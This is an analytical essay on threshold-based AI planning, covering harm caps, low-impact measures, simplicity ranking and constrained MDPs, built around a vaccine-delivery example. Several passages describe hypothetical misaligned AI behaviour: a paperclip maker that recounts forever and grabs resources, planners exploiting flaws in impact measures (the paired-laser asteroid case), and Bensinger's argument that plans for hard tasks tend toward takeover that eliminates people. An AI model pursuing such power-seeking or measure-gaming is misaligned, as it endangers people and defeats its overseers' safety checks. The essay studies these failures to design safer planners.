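Suppose a motorcycle courier is expected to deliver vaccines in one hour, with doses that last four hours in a cool box, and a refrigerated van is expected to take six hours, with doses that last twelve. The van can be six hours late and the motorcycle only three, but the motorcycle's trip can take four times as long as estimated and the van's only twice as long. To say which plan is more robust, somebody has to decide whether a three-hour delay on a one-hour trip is as big an error as a six-hour delay on a six-hour trip. That seems hard to do without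 some view about which delay is more likely.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises a version of this worry about Robust Decision Making, a related method that RAND researchers developed for long-term policy. Analysts simulate candidate policies under many possible futures and look for one that performs reasonably well across them. In one example from the paper, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies using 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and climate.

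"A wider range of futures" needs a measure of width, and that measure may just be a probability. According to an argument going back to the statistician Leonard Savage, if a planner assigns probabilities to different probability models, they combine into one overall probability, just as the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 combined into 0.0088. The robust satisficer would then have the single probability that was supposed to be unavailable.

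Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that when the evidence is thin, perhaps no single model is correct, in which case the size of a group of models isn't the probability that the group contains the correct one. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they find the objection harder to evade when the planner counts possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen. The old bridge is either sound or weakened, so the reply doesn't seem to help much with the shortcut.

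They are more positive about the satisficing half of the method, which they defend by comparing probability models to voters in an election. If every voter backs only its favourite policy, a tax combined with a subsidy might beat a tax alone by 60% to 40%. But if someone splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under *approval voting*, where voters back every policy they find good enough, most supporters of one version would also back the other, which removes the problem. An AI planner can easily generate fifty slightly different van routes, so the verdict shouldn't depend on how finely the search divides the routes.

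This defence works only if "good enough" is a fixed level. The RAND researchers usually judge policies by *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available, so adding a new policy can change which of the old ones are acceptable, just as adding the boat changed the vaccine planner's choice under slack. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer fixed thresholds. They also allow that robust satisficing might only be a requirement that an option has to meet, with the final choice made on other grounds, as in the filter. Their conclusions are tentative, partly because some other voting method might do better than approval voting.

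A planner that filters first can use the idea without maximising robustness. For instance, it could require that a plan still meets every threshold if the journey takes twice as long as estimated, then rank the plans that pass by number of steps, as before.

### Rechecking the paperclips

Requiring a minimum level of confidence can solve the problem of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which never stops because it might have miscounted. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives a version in which the agent needs only ten paperclips.

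Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure after its first count, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, bringing it to 99.99%, then 99.999% and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and the agent has no other goal it would rather spend the time and materials on. Bostrom imagines it then building a huge computer to clarify its thinking, in case it has failed in some obscure way.

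A confidence minimum of 95% removes the incentive to keep recounting, because one count is enough to meet it. But a plan to recount forever also meets the minimum, so what the agent does depends on how it ranks the plans that pass. Ranking them by fewest steps makes it stop after one count, while ranking them by confidence makes it recount forever again.

Adding a maximum on confidence, such as 99%, would be a mistake because it rejects plans for being too reliable. The vaccine planner would have to turn down any van with a 99.8% chance of arriving, or make the van less reliable until it met the limit. Limits on effort are more sensible. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested restricting the agent's computation, energy and working area, along with accepting a certainty of 89 to 95%.

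A deadline also helps. If the doses have to arrive by 6 p.m., nothing the planner does after that can make on-time delivery more likely, so it has no reason to keep working on the delivery. Before 6 p.m., though, closing the highway still raises the probability of success.

The IEET essay also suggests that an AI might not estimate probabilities the way people do. If so, a designer who asks for 95% can't assume that the agent's 95% means what a person would mean by it. The later question of statistical error in the estimates is a milder form of the same problem.

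### What counts as harm

A cap on expected harm limits the average amount of harm, while a cap on the probability of catastrophe limits the chance of exceeding some very bad level. The vaccine planner has so far used a third measure, the probability that anybody at all comes to serious harm. These can disagree completely. Here are three more ways to get the doses to the clinic:

| Plan | Chance that anybody is hurt | Expected number hurt | Chance that at least 100 are hurt |
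|---|---|---|---|
| Use a tired driver, with a 2% chance of hurting one person | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Share a truck with a tank of chlorine, with a 0.05% chance of hurting 1,000 people | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Force a way through a crowd, certainly hurting one person | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A cap of 0.01 on the first measure accepts only the chlorine truck, even though it is the only plan that could hurt a thousand people. A cap of 0.1 on expected injuries accepts only the tired driver. A cap of 0.0001 on the probability of catastrophe rejects the chlorine truck but accepts the other two plans, including the one that is certain to injure someone. Applying all three caps rejects all three plans, which seems right.

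Expected harm, like expected doses, can be dominated by a very unlikely outcome. An ordinary delivery can then fail the threshold because of a guess about a disaster that almost certainly won't happen. Limiting the probability of catastrophe avoids this, but the designer then has to define catastrophe, and if the definition is at least 100 injuries, the limit ignores an outcome with 99.

A harm cap also can't be the only threshold. If harm means accidents on the way to the clinic, the least harmful plan is to stay at home and do nothing.

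### Harm compared with doing nothing

One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought the paperclip problem could be solved easily by telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without preventing the world from going on as usual. But "as usual" is hard to specify precisely enough for a machine.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to do this. They compare the world in which the AI runs with the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning it on. (To make the second world possible, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.) The AI then maximises

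*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* is the utility of its task, *R* is its impact, meaning the difference between the two worlds, and *μ* sets how much impact matters. They put an upper bound on *u* but not on *R*, so that a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task.

The atoms in the two worlds will differ whatever the AI does, and small causes can have large effects. If the AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast, the voter may swing a close election, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this should count as high impact, since nobody could have predicted it. They therefore compare the probabilities of broad features of the world. In one version, the designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact is then

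*R* = max<sub>*v*</sub> |*P*(*v* | AI on) − *P*(*v* | AI off)|

where *v* runs over the possible combinations of values. The hope is that an AI can't seize much power without disturbing some of these variables in a predictable way. Another version asks how much data about the distant future an ideal reasoner would need in order to tell whether the AI had ever run. The more data it would need, the lower the impact.

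Such measures have a big advantage over a list of injuries, because nobody has to think of every harm in advance. But they also count good changes as impact, including the arrival of 100 doses at the clinic. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by comparing only worlds in which the task succeeds. If the AI's task is to pick the best of a thousand stocks, they compare its world with one in which a random pick happened to be the best. Similarly, the vaccine planner's world should resemble one in which the doses arrived without the planner's help. A plan that uses a single van easily meets this standard, unlike one that closes the highway.

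The comparison still depends on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose the helicopter plan has a 0.02 probability of serious harm, and the cap allows a plan to *add* at most 0.01 to that probability.

| What happens without the plan | Serious harm without it | Harm the helicopter adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wait for the planner, and only travel accidents count | 0 | 0.02 | fails |
| There is no planner, so a nurse drives to fetch the doses | 0.03 | −0.01 | passes |
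| Staff wait for the planner, and illness among unvaccinated patients counts | 0.05 | about −0.03 | passes |

The helicopter is the same in every row. The second row uses Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, but they note that if the AI fails to turn on, people will probably try again. A realistic version of that row might therefore have the same planner sending the same helicopter an hour later, and the helicopter would then add almost nothing.

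In another example, they choose the baseline deliberately. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, with one supplying the *x*-coordinate and the other the *y*-coordinate. Each measures its impact as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and little would change. Both therefore count as having a low impact, even though together they deflect the asteroid. This is a clever way to get useful work out of a cautious system, but it also shows how far measured impact can be from actual impact.

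If the baseline is bad enough, almost any plan can pass a cap on harm above that baseline. In the last row of the table, a plan with a 0.06 probability of serious harm would pass, because 0.05 of that risk would exist without the plan. But a cap that ignores the baseline rejects the helicopter even when the alternative is to send a nurse by a more dangerous road.

The fixed cap seems better for catastrophes. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that left the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if we discovered it was already unavoidable, so a result can be catastrophic without being much worse than the best available one. A designer could reasonably put a fixed cap on the probability of catastrophe and compare smaller harms with what would otherwise happen.

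### Choosing the levels

Some levels follow from the purpose of the task. The retirement saver needs $1 million, and the clinic needs 100 doses because it has 100 patients. Schwartz and colleagues mention a business that chooses its target return by looking at its competitors. But people using the method often have to set the level themselves. Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in the RAND literature about what counts as "small" regret.

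Current human practice is an obvious starting point for setting the success and harm thresholds. If the usual couriers deliver all the doses on 95 trips out of 100, and the clinic accepts this, 0.95 is a defensible minimum for the probability of success. Thresholds for rare harms are harder to set this way. Even 300 trips without a serious accident don't show that the couriers' risk is below 0.01 per trip, because a risk of exactly 0.01 would still produce 300 accident-free trips about 5% of the time. The couriers may also be taking risks that nobody would choose if there were a better option.

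Another method is to start with a harm cap so strict that no plan passes, then loosen it until one does. With the four original vaccine plans and the other thresholds fixed, suppose the cap starts at 0.0001 and doubles each time. Nothing passes until the cap reaches 0.0032, which admits the two vans with checks, whose harm is 0.003. The designer stops there, so the helicopter, with a harm of 0.02, is still excluded. If the cap instead starts at 0.002 and rises tenfold, its next value is 0.02. The helicopter then passes along with both van plans, and the planner chooses it because it has the fewest steps.

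Let *a* be the measured harm of a useful plan, and let *c* be the lowest measured harm among plans that meet the other thresholds but that the designer wants to keep out. If the cap starts below *a* and is multiplied by *k* at each step, it is still below *ka* when the useful plan first passes. So the useful plan passes before any unwanted one if *ka* ≤ *c*. In this example, *a* is 0.003 and *c* is 0.02, so *c*/*a* is about 6.7. Doubling the cap at each step is therefore safe, but a tenfold increase might not be.

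This result relies on several assumptions:

- The measure gives every catastrophic plan a higher score than at least one useful plan. A harm that is absent from the measure breaks this assumption.
- The cap starts low enough and rises in small enough steps. The designer needs at least a rough idea of the scale, for example from the measured impact of making one phone call.
- The search finds the useful plan by the time the cap reaches it. Otherwise the designer sees no passing plan and keeps loosening.
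- The designer stops at the first useful plan and doesn't keep going in search of a better one.

With very small increments, this procedure finds the plan with the least measured harm that meets the other thresholds. That is why it selected the two vans with checks, which take eight steps, over the van with backup, which takes five. A designer who wants simplicity to matter has to set the harm threshold somewhat above the level at which the first plan passes. Setting the success threshold in the same way would be unwise, because in the first set of vaccine plans, lowering it from 1 until a plan passes selects the highway closure again.

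Gradually loosening a penalty can leave a wider safe range than loosening a cap. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, the designer would start with *μ* so large that the AI does nothing, which scores 0, and then reduce it. Suppose a useful plan has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing once *μ* falls below 0.9, and the catastrophic plan outscores the useful one only when *μ* falls below 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The AI therefore chooses the useful, safe plan over an 81-fold range of *μ*. With a harm cap, it would do so over only a tenfold range, from 1 to 10.

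But if the catastrophic plan's impact is 1.05, it beats doing nothing once *μ* falls below about 0.95, before the useful plan does. The AI then goes straight from doing nothing to causing a catastrophe. With these three options, the useful plan comes first only if it has more utility per unit of impact than the catastrophe. A cap on impact that rises by 0.01 at a time would still let the useful plan through first, because the catastrophe's extra 0.1 of utility doesn't affect the filter.

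Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider this kind of tuning especially safe. A designer could reduce *μ* a million times with no effect, and the next reduction could take the AI from inaction to danger. They also doubt that a safe setting always exists. News that the AI had done something might itself affect economic policy and the future development of AI, so any useful action could have a large impact. Under a strict enough measure, even delivering the vaccine in a single van would exceed the cap.

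## Ranking the passing plans by simplicity

Even well-chosen thresholds usually leave more than one plan. In the vaccine example, they leave B (the van with backup) and D (the two vans with checks), and the planner picks B because it has five steps and D has eight. But counting steps is only one way to measure simplicity, and a different plan may be simplest by another measure.

### Four measures that can disagree

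The *number of steps* in a plan is easy to compute once someone has chosen a list of basic actions, but the count depends on that list. "Drive to the clinic" is one step for a dispatcher and thousands for a program that controls the steering wheel.

*Description length* is the length of the shortest text that specifies the plan in a stated language. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, give the exact version for a string of symbols *x*:

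*C<sub>U</sub>*(*x*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x*}

Here *U* is an interpreter for some programming language, *p* is a program that makes it print *x*, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. The length of the shortest such program is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *x*. No program can compute it for every *x*, or even get within a fixed margin of it, so a working system needs a cruder measure. *CLX* (2018) describes one for a tool that converts data from one format to another. The tool finds every possible conversion plan for a given pattern, offers the one with the smallest description length as the default, and lists some runners-up in case the user wanted something else.

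A third measure is the *computation the planner uses to find a plan*. A fourth is the *number of things the plan changes in the world*, compared with the planner doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of impact is of this kind.

A puzzle game shows how far steps and description length can diverge. In Lightbot, a player programs a robot to switch on all the lights in a world of blocks, using five basic actions such as walking and turning. The player can also store a sequence of actions as a sub-process and call it with a single instruction. Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, compare two solutions to the same puzzle:

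| Solution | Actions the robot takes | Instructions in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest actions | 46 | 29 |
| Shortest known program | 87 | 22 |

Ranking by number of steps selects the first solution, while ranking by description length selects the second, even though the robot then takes nearly twice as many actions. People also tend to favor shorter descriptions. Among 164 participants with no programming experience, those who could store sub-processes wrote shorter programs than those who couldn't, but their robots took more actions. This happened even without instructions about length. It may not show a deep preference for simple structure, though, because shorter programs also take less work to write.

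Search effort can also differ from the number of steps. *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* (2011) studies a class of problems whose shortest solutions can have exponentially many steps. Its algorithm still solves them in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the problem's size) because it writes the solutions with *macros*, which are named sequences much like Lightbot's sub-processes. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, but the rule for making them fits in a couple of sentences. However, *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) argues that long plans probably can't always be compressed, whatever format the planner uses.

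Ranking plans by how many things they change can produce yet another order. A planner with enough authority might close a highway with two phone calls. This plan has fewer steps than sending a van with backup and is quicker to describe, but it disrupts thousands of journeys.

### Description length depends on the language

Suppose a language has one word for each basic action, so that plan B takes five words and plan D takes eight. If we add the word "convoy" to mean the whole of D, then D takes one word while B still takes five, and the ranking reverses. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes doing the same with programming languages, by copying an existing language but making one very short program trigger a long one. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that any string has minimal complexity on some machine.

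The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. If *U* is a suitably general language, then for every other language *V* there is a constant *c* such that

*C<sub>U</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *C<sub>V</sub>*(*x*) + *c* for every *x*

The constant is roughly the length of the instructions for translating *V* into *U*. Since it doesn't depend on *x*, it hardly matters when *x* is very long. Bauwens and colleagues quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, a difference small enough to ignore when measuring a text as long as *War and Peace*.

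It isn't good enough for the vaccine plans. Naming one of 1,000 basic actions takes about 10 bits, so B takes about 50 bits and D about 80. A discrepancy of hundreds of bits could easily outweigh the 30-bit difference between them. Even for very long plans, the ranking depends on the gap between the best two, which can be tiny.

For prediction, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a way to reduce the problem. A predictor that starts with a lot of background knowledge is effectively continuing a long sequence, and its predictions then hardly depend on the language. An agent that acts may not be so lucky. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives simpler environments more weight and then maximises its expected reward. They describe languages that make AIXI misbehave drastically. (The language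 here affects what AIXI expects to happen, not how it ranks plans by length, so for the vaccine planner this is a warning rather than a proof.)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that requiring a "natural" language, perhaps one that is easy to translate into some reference language, only moves the choice to the reference language. A designer who ranks plans by description length should at least fix the vocabulary before seeing the candidates, so that nobody can add "convoy" afterwards.

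### Are simple plans easier to check and less likely to fail?

One reason to prefer simple plans is that people can check them. A doctor at the clinic can read five steps faster than eight, and she is less likely to miss something. But she also needs to know what the steps will lead to, which can be very hard to evaluate even for a plan as short as "close the highway". A short description can also unfold into a long plan. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* proves that if a plan has a compact macro description, a computer can look up any single step efficiently without writing out the rest. This makes spot checks quick, but if the full plan has a million steps, something could still go wrong at any of them.

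Simple plans also seem to have fewer points of failure. If every step must succeed, and each independently has a 0.99 probability of success, then a five-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.951 and an eight-step plan with probability 0.99<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.923.

Among the three van plans, by contrast, the longer ones are more likely to succeed, because their extra steps are backups and checks, which catch failures instead of adding them. A step count doesn't distinguish steps that catch failures from steps that add them, so a planner that minimises it has a reason to drop every check that the thresholds don't require.

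Ranking by simplicity also involves some double counting, because the world model's estimate of a plan's chance of success already accounts for what could go wrong. Rewarding brevity as well only makes sense if the estimate leaves out some failures, and leaves out more of them for longer plans. That seems plausible to me of models in general, but it makes the case for simplicity depend on how the model errs.

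Results on household tasks in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) suggest that whether a plan could be executed depended far more on using actions the simulation allows than on being short. The paper notes that short plans have fewer conditions to satisfy but tend to leave things out. The language model GPT-2 wrote plans that averaged 4.24 steps, and a simulated agent could execute 39% of them. The agent could execute only 8% of GPT-3's plans, which averaged 9.7 steps, but it could execute all the plans written by people, which averaged 9.66. Translating the steps of another model, Codex, into allowed actions raised the share of its plans that could be executed from 18% to 79%, while their average length barely changed, from 7.22 steps to 7.13.

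A preference for short plans might also keep the planner from searching widely enough to find an extreme plan. With 1,000 basic actions, there are 10<sup>15</sup> sequences of five steps and 10<sup>24</sup> of eight, so a search that starts with the shortest plans and stops at five steps examines about a billionth as many as one that continues to eight. But this benefit depends on searching the shortest plans first, and a planner that generates all 10<sup>24</sup> sequences before picking the shortest passing plan doesn't get it. Some extreme plans, like the highway closure, are also short enough for the planner to find early.

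### Would a short, successful plan be safe?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). Bensinger claims that executing this plan would very probably kill everyone.

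He argues that the danger is "in the task itself" because a task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes potential threats, whatever its goal is. People are a potential threat, and their bodies, food and air are resources.

Readers took "weighted by length" to mean that shorter plans are more probable. One way to make this precise is to give each plan *p* the weight

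2<sup>−*ℓ*(*p*)</sup> × (the chance that *p* succeeds)

where *ℓ*(*p*) is its length in bits. In the discussion under Bensinger's essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope asked which weighting and which formal language he had in mind, and the "convoy" example shows why that matters.

A commenter raised a different objection, that seizing power might make a plan longer. A fully worked-out plan to take over the world could easily be more complex than a plan that just does the job, and a preference for simplicity would then count against it. Under the formula, each extra bit halves a plan's weight, while raising its chance of success from 0.5 to 1 doubles the weight. So if a harmless plan works half the time, a takeover plan that is certain to work gets more weight only if it is less than one bit longer.

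Takeover plans could be numerous enough to offset their greater length, because a plan that overpowers all opposition may still work after many small changes. About a million equally long variants would offset 20 extra bits. The commenter anticipated this objection and replied that there might still be too few variants. The number of variants makes no difference if the planner takes the shortest passing plan instead of drawing at random.

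The formula also makes it possible to separate the difficulty of the task from the preference for simplicity. Suppose a takeover always succeeds with a probability of 0.99, and compare it with a single harmless plan:

| Task | Harmless plan's chance of success | Extra bits at which the takeover has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| Extremely hard | one in a billion | 29.9 |

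The preference for short plans is the same in every row, but the harder the task, the more length a takeover can add to a plan before a plan without one ranks higher. So the commenter's objection is strong for delivering vaccines and weaker for the kind of goal Bensinger has in mind. Neither of them estimates how many bits seizing power would add, so the dispute remains open.

A footnote in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) fits this reading. Bensinger suggests that everyday plans seem safe because they are weak, or because human brains produced them. He also grants that random plans aren't a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems.

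A planner with a filter differs from Bensinger's thought experiment in another way, because it knows more about a plan than that it would succeed. If its harm estimates are right, the harm cap removes the deadly plans before the ranking begins, and for an extremely hard task the planner may return no plan at all. If the estimates miss the harm, the ranking offers little protection, particularly when every harmless plan has already failed the success threshold. (Another reader suspected that short plans for hard tasks would be deadly mainly because they would hand the work to some other AI.)

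### Does simplicity help with acting, or only with predicting?

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, asked whether Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, has an instrumental version that applies to actions. He saw a clear reason to prefer simplicity in predictions. Probabilities have to add up to one, so only a few hypotheses can be very probable, and only a few can have short codes. Expected utilities don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the planner discovers that the helicopter would deliver more doses than it thought, it doesn't have to lower its estimate for the van. A big table of what to do in every situation is as good as an elegant rule that leads to the same actions.

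Several people replied that simplicity in action comes from simplicity in prediction. One imagined an agent that draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and then follows the best policy for it. If the agent's beliefs make simple hypotheses more probable, the policy will be simple too, because "take this hypothesis and find the best policy for it" is a short description of the policy. They noted that finding the best policy may take too much computation, which complicates the argument.

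Another suggestion was to treat the agent's own actions as uncertain events and ask which actions are probable given that things go well. Instrumental simplicity then becomes a special case of ordinary simplicity. Demski objected that the preference for simple policies then seemed more like a flaw than an advantage, since it was just an assumption with no clear purpose.

Demski first assumed that machine-learning engineers push networks towards simplicity in the same way whether they predict or act. A commenter corrected him by pointing out that several leading algorithms for learning to act reward *entropy*, which encourages varied behaviour, while the techniques that favour simple networks mostly appear in the parts that make predictions. The commenter guessed that simplicity helps an agent only with prediction, unless other agents need to understand it, predict it or avoid being exploited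 by it.

There is evidence that simplicity helps with prediction. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) represents an agent's behaviour as a program and uses the program to predict what the agent will do next. Shorter programs tended to predict more accurately, even though the method didn't reward shortness when scoring them. This supports describing a van driver's habits briefly, but it doesn't support giving the driver a shorter plan. Even for hypotheses, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* reports no consensus on whether the justification for simplicity is metaphysical, epistemic or pragmatic.

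Two of the replies give the vaccine planner a better reason to prefer B. The first is that the planner's estimates of how well each plan will work are noisy, and leaning towards simpler plans can reduce the influence of that noise, as it does when fitting a curve to data. The second is that complicated rules leave more unclear cases, which people can exploit, while a five-step plan is easier for drivers and clinic staff to follow without misunderstanding it. A planner with perfect estimates and nobody else to coordinate with would have neither reason and should prefer D, which is slightly better than B on doses, success and harm.

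### The last criterion takes all the pressure

The planner minimises the ranking criterion as hard as it can, whatever the reason for choosing it. If the criterion is measured impact, the pressure to exploit flaws in the measure is constant. *Mild optimization* warns that the planner always has a reason to search through strange, extreme plans for one that scores lower, even if only in the twentieth decimal place.

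A step count is better behaved in one respect. It is a whole number and can't fall below zero, so once the planner knows that no passing plan has fewer than five steps, there is nothing left to gain. A measured impact of 0.0031 can nearly always become 0.00309. But each measure of simplicity gives a planner something to exploit:

| Measure | How a plan can score well without being simple |
|---|---|
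| Number of steps | Bundle many actions into one, as in "close the highway" |
| Description length | Refer to a long text elsewhere, as in "follow the army's manual" |
| Computation spent on the search | Leave the difficult decisions to the driver |
| Things changed in the world | Change only things that the measure leaves out |

Minimising the effort of thinking gives the planner a reason to stop, so it might seem safer. The AI alignment writers Thane Ruthenis and Alex Turner disagreed about something close to this. Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes an agent with a general-purpose search, which takes a world model and target values for parts of it, and returns actions that bring those parts as close to the targets as possible. Ruthenis wrote the search as an *argmin*, the mathematical notation for the option that makes a quantity smallest. Turner said that including an argmin in a model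 of an agent's motivation made him extremely nervous, even if Ruthenis's argument didn't depend on it.

Ruthenis conceded that the notation was somewhat misleading. He said the search solves the problem efficiently rather than looking for the best possible plan, and the mental resources it spends are among the things it tries to minimise. The problem it receives also specifies how hard to search, for instance through a satisficing threshold or a required probability of success. He added that his earlier version worked without an argmin. In a later comment on *Value Formation*, Turner still doubted that the search is a minimiser.

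Ruthenis's answer removes one worry, because a planner that minimises thought won't spend a year raising its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. But estimating harm also takes thought. If the vaccine planner counts that work as effort, it scores better by estimating harm crudely, and a crude estimate is more likely to let a dangerous plan through the filter.

### Stopping at "simple enough"

The obvious remedy is to treat simplicity like everything else and give it a threshold. The planner may then return any plan in

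{*p* ∈ *F* : *r*(*p*) ≤ *r*<sub>max</sub>}

where *F* is the set of passing plans, *r* counts steps and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the most steps the designer will accept. *Mild optimization* recommends the same attitude to impact: the AI should get it pretty low and then regard that as good enough.

A fixed limit on plan length can save a lot of searching. To be sure that B is the shortest passing plan, the planner has to rule out every plan of four steps or fewer, and with 1,000 basic actions there are about 10<sup>12</sup> of those. With a limit of eight steps, it can stop as soon as it finds either B or D. Accepting any plan within three steps of the shortest would allow the same two plans, but the planner would have to find the shortest one first, which requires the search that the limit was meant to avoid.

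The designer still has to choose the limit. A limit of six steps leaves only B, and a limit of four leaves no plans, since the helicopter fails on harm. A limit tight enough to leave a single plan gives the same answer as minimising the number of steps, while a looser one leaves several good enough plans. If the planner takes the first plan it finds, the result depends on the order of its search. If it chooses the least harmful plan, it picks D, which puts all the optimisation pressure on the harm estimates. It could also draw a plan at random, but then someone has to set each plan's probability.

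## Keeping the thresholds over many steps and many tasks

So far the vaccine planner has chosen a complete plan and carried it out. On a real delivery it would learn things along the way, such as that a road has flooded, and could choose again each time. The thresholds then have to cover a series of choices, and the result depends on when the planner applies them.

The usual model for such problems is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The agent is in one of several states, and each action moves it to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each move brings a reward or a penalty. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state.

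A *constrained* MDP adds limits on the expected totals of other quantities, such as harm. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* sets out much of the theory. The best policy has the lowest expected cost among those that stay within the limits. This resembles filtering before ranking, but the harm cap now applies to a policy's average harm over everything that might happen.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) objects that a constrained MDP can limit only the expected value of a cost, not the probability of breaking a rule. But if the designer sets the cost to 1 when anyone is seriously harmed during the task and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of serious harm, which is what the vaccine planner's cap limits.

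### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the van can take a fast route or a slow one, and the harm cap is 0.01.

| Policy | Expected cost | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the fast route | 1 | 0.02 |
| Always take the slow route | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 3 | 0.01 |

A filter on each route allows only the slow one. But in a constrained MDP, the coin toss is also a valid policy, and it meets the cap on average at a cost of 3. No other mixture meets the cap at a lower cost. If the van takes the fast route with probability *q*, the harm is 0.02*q* and the cost is 5 − 4*q*, so the cap limits *q* to 0.5.

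*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024), a paper on assigning patients to treatments, restates two of Altman's results. An agent that may randomise can ignore how it reached its current state without doing any worse, and it needs no more random actions than there are limits.

Whether the toss respects the cap depends on what the cap is for. If the cap is meant to limit the number of accidents over many deliveries, the toss is as good as a single route with a harm of 0.01. If it is a promise to everyone on the road, the toss breaks it half the time. In practice, a planner that rechecks its plan after the coin lands on "fast" will calculate a harm of 0.02 and reject the plan.

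### Planning and replanning can disagree

The same thing can happen without a coin. Suppose the van drives to a village where, half the time, a nurse is waiting to take the doses the rest of the way safely. Otherwise the van continues along a cliff road with a 2% risk of serious harm. The whole plan has a risk of

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

so it passes the filter. But if the van reaches the village and finds no nurse, the risk of the remaining plan is 0.02. A planner that reapplies the cap at this point stops, and 100 doses of vaccine spoil in the village.

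The planner approved the plan because it mispredicted its own behaviour. It expected to deliver the doses whether or not the nurse was there, but it would deliver them only about half the time. If it had predicted this, the plan would have failed the success threshold, and the planner could have looked for a better plan before the van left.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to go through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B is clear. The limit on expected damage is 5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time then reports that A is rocky, which raises the expected damage there to 8.

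The policy that is best at the outset still sends the rover into A, because the expected damage would have been 2 if the sensor had reported no rocks, and the average of 8 and 2 is within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction", because in half of all runs the rover enters A after the sensor has reported rocks, when the expected damage is over the limit and a safe tunnel is available.

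Replanning after the report sends the rover into B, but it also lowers the expected reward. In a simplified version, sticking with A whatever the sensor reports earns an expected reward of 12, and committing to B at the outset earns 10. A rover that starts out intending to use A and then replans does worse than one that commits to B. Breaking the original plan at least avoids damage to the rover, whereas stopping the van in the village avoids the cliff road but leaves the patients without vaccine.

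The original plan can also be too strict. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example published by Haviv in 1996. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half the time, it randomly ends up in a place where it will spend 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it can choose an option that pays $10 per step or one that pays $20 per step and puts it in bad states 10% of the time. Choosing the $20 option would bring the average to (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so under a policy made at the start, the agent has to choose the $10 option. But an agent that has reached the choice has already avoided the worse place, and the $20 option would be within the limit if the agent started there.

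### Risk budgets

A *risk budget* is a way to stop the planner from forgetting what it has already taken into account. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) defines it as a threshold on the probability of failure over the whole planning horizon. The planner divides the budget among the situations that might arise, then checks later decisions against what it has set aside for them. If Δ is the current budget, *r* is the risk of the next step, and situation *i* follows with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and receives budget Δ<sub>*i*</sub>, the division must satisfy

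*r* + Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*Δ<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ Δ

In the village example, driving to the village and handing the doses to the nurse carry no risk, so the planner can allow a risk of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 if there is no nurse. The cliff road is then within budget, so the van keeps going.

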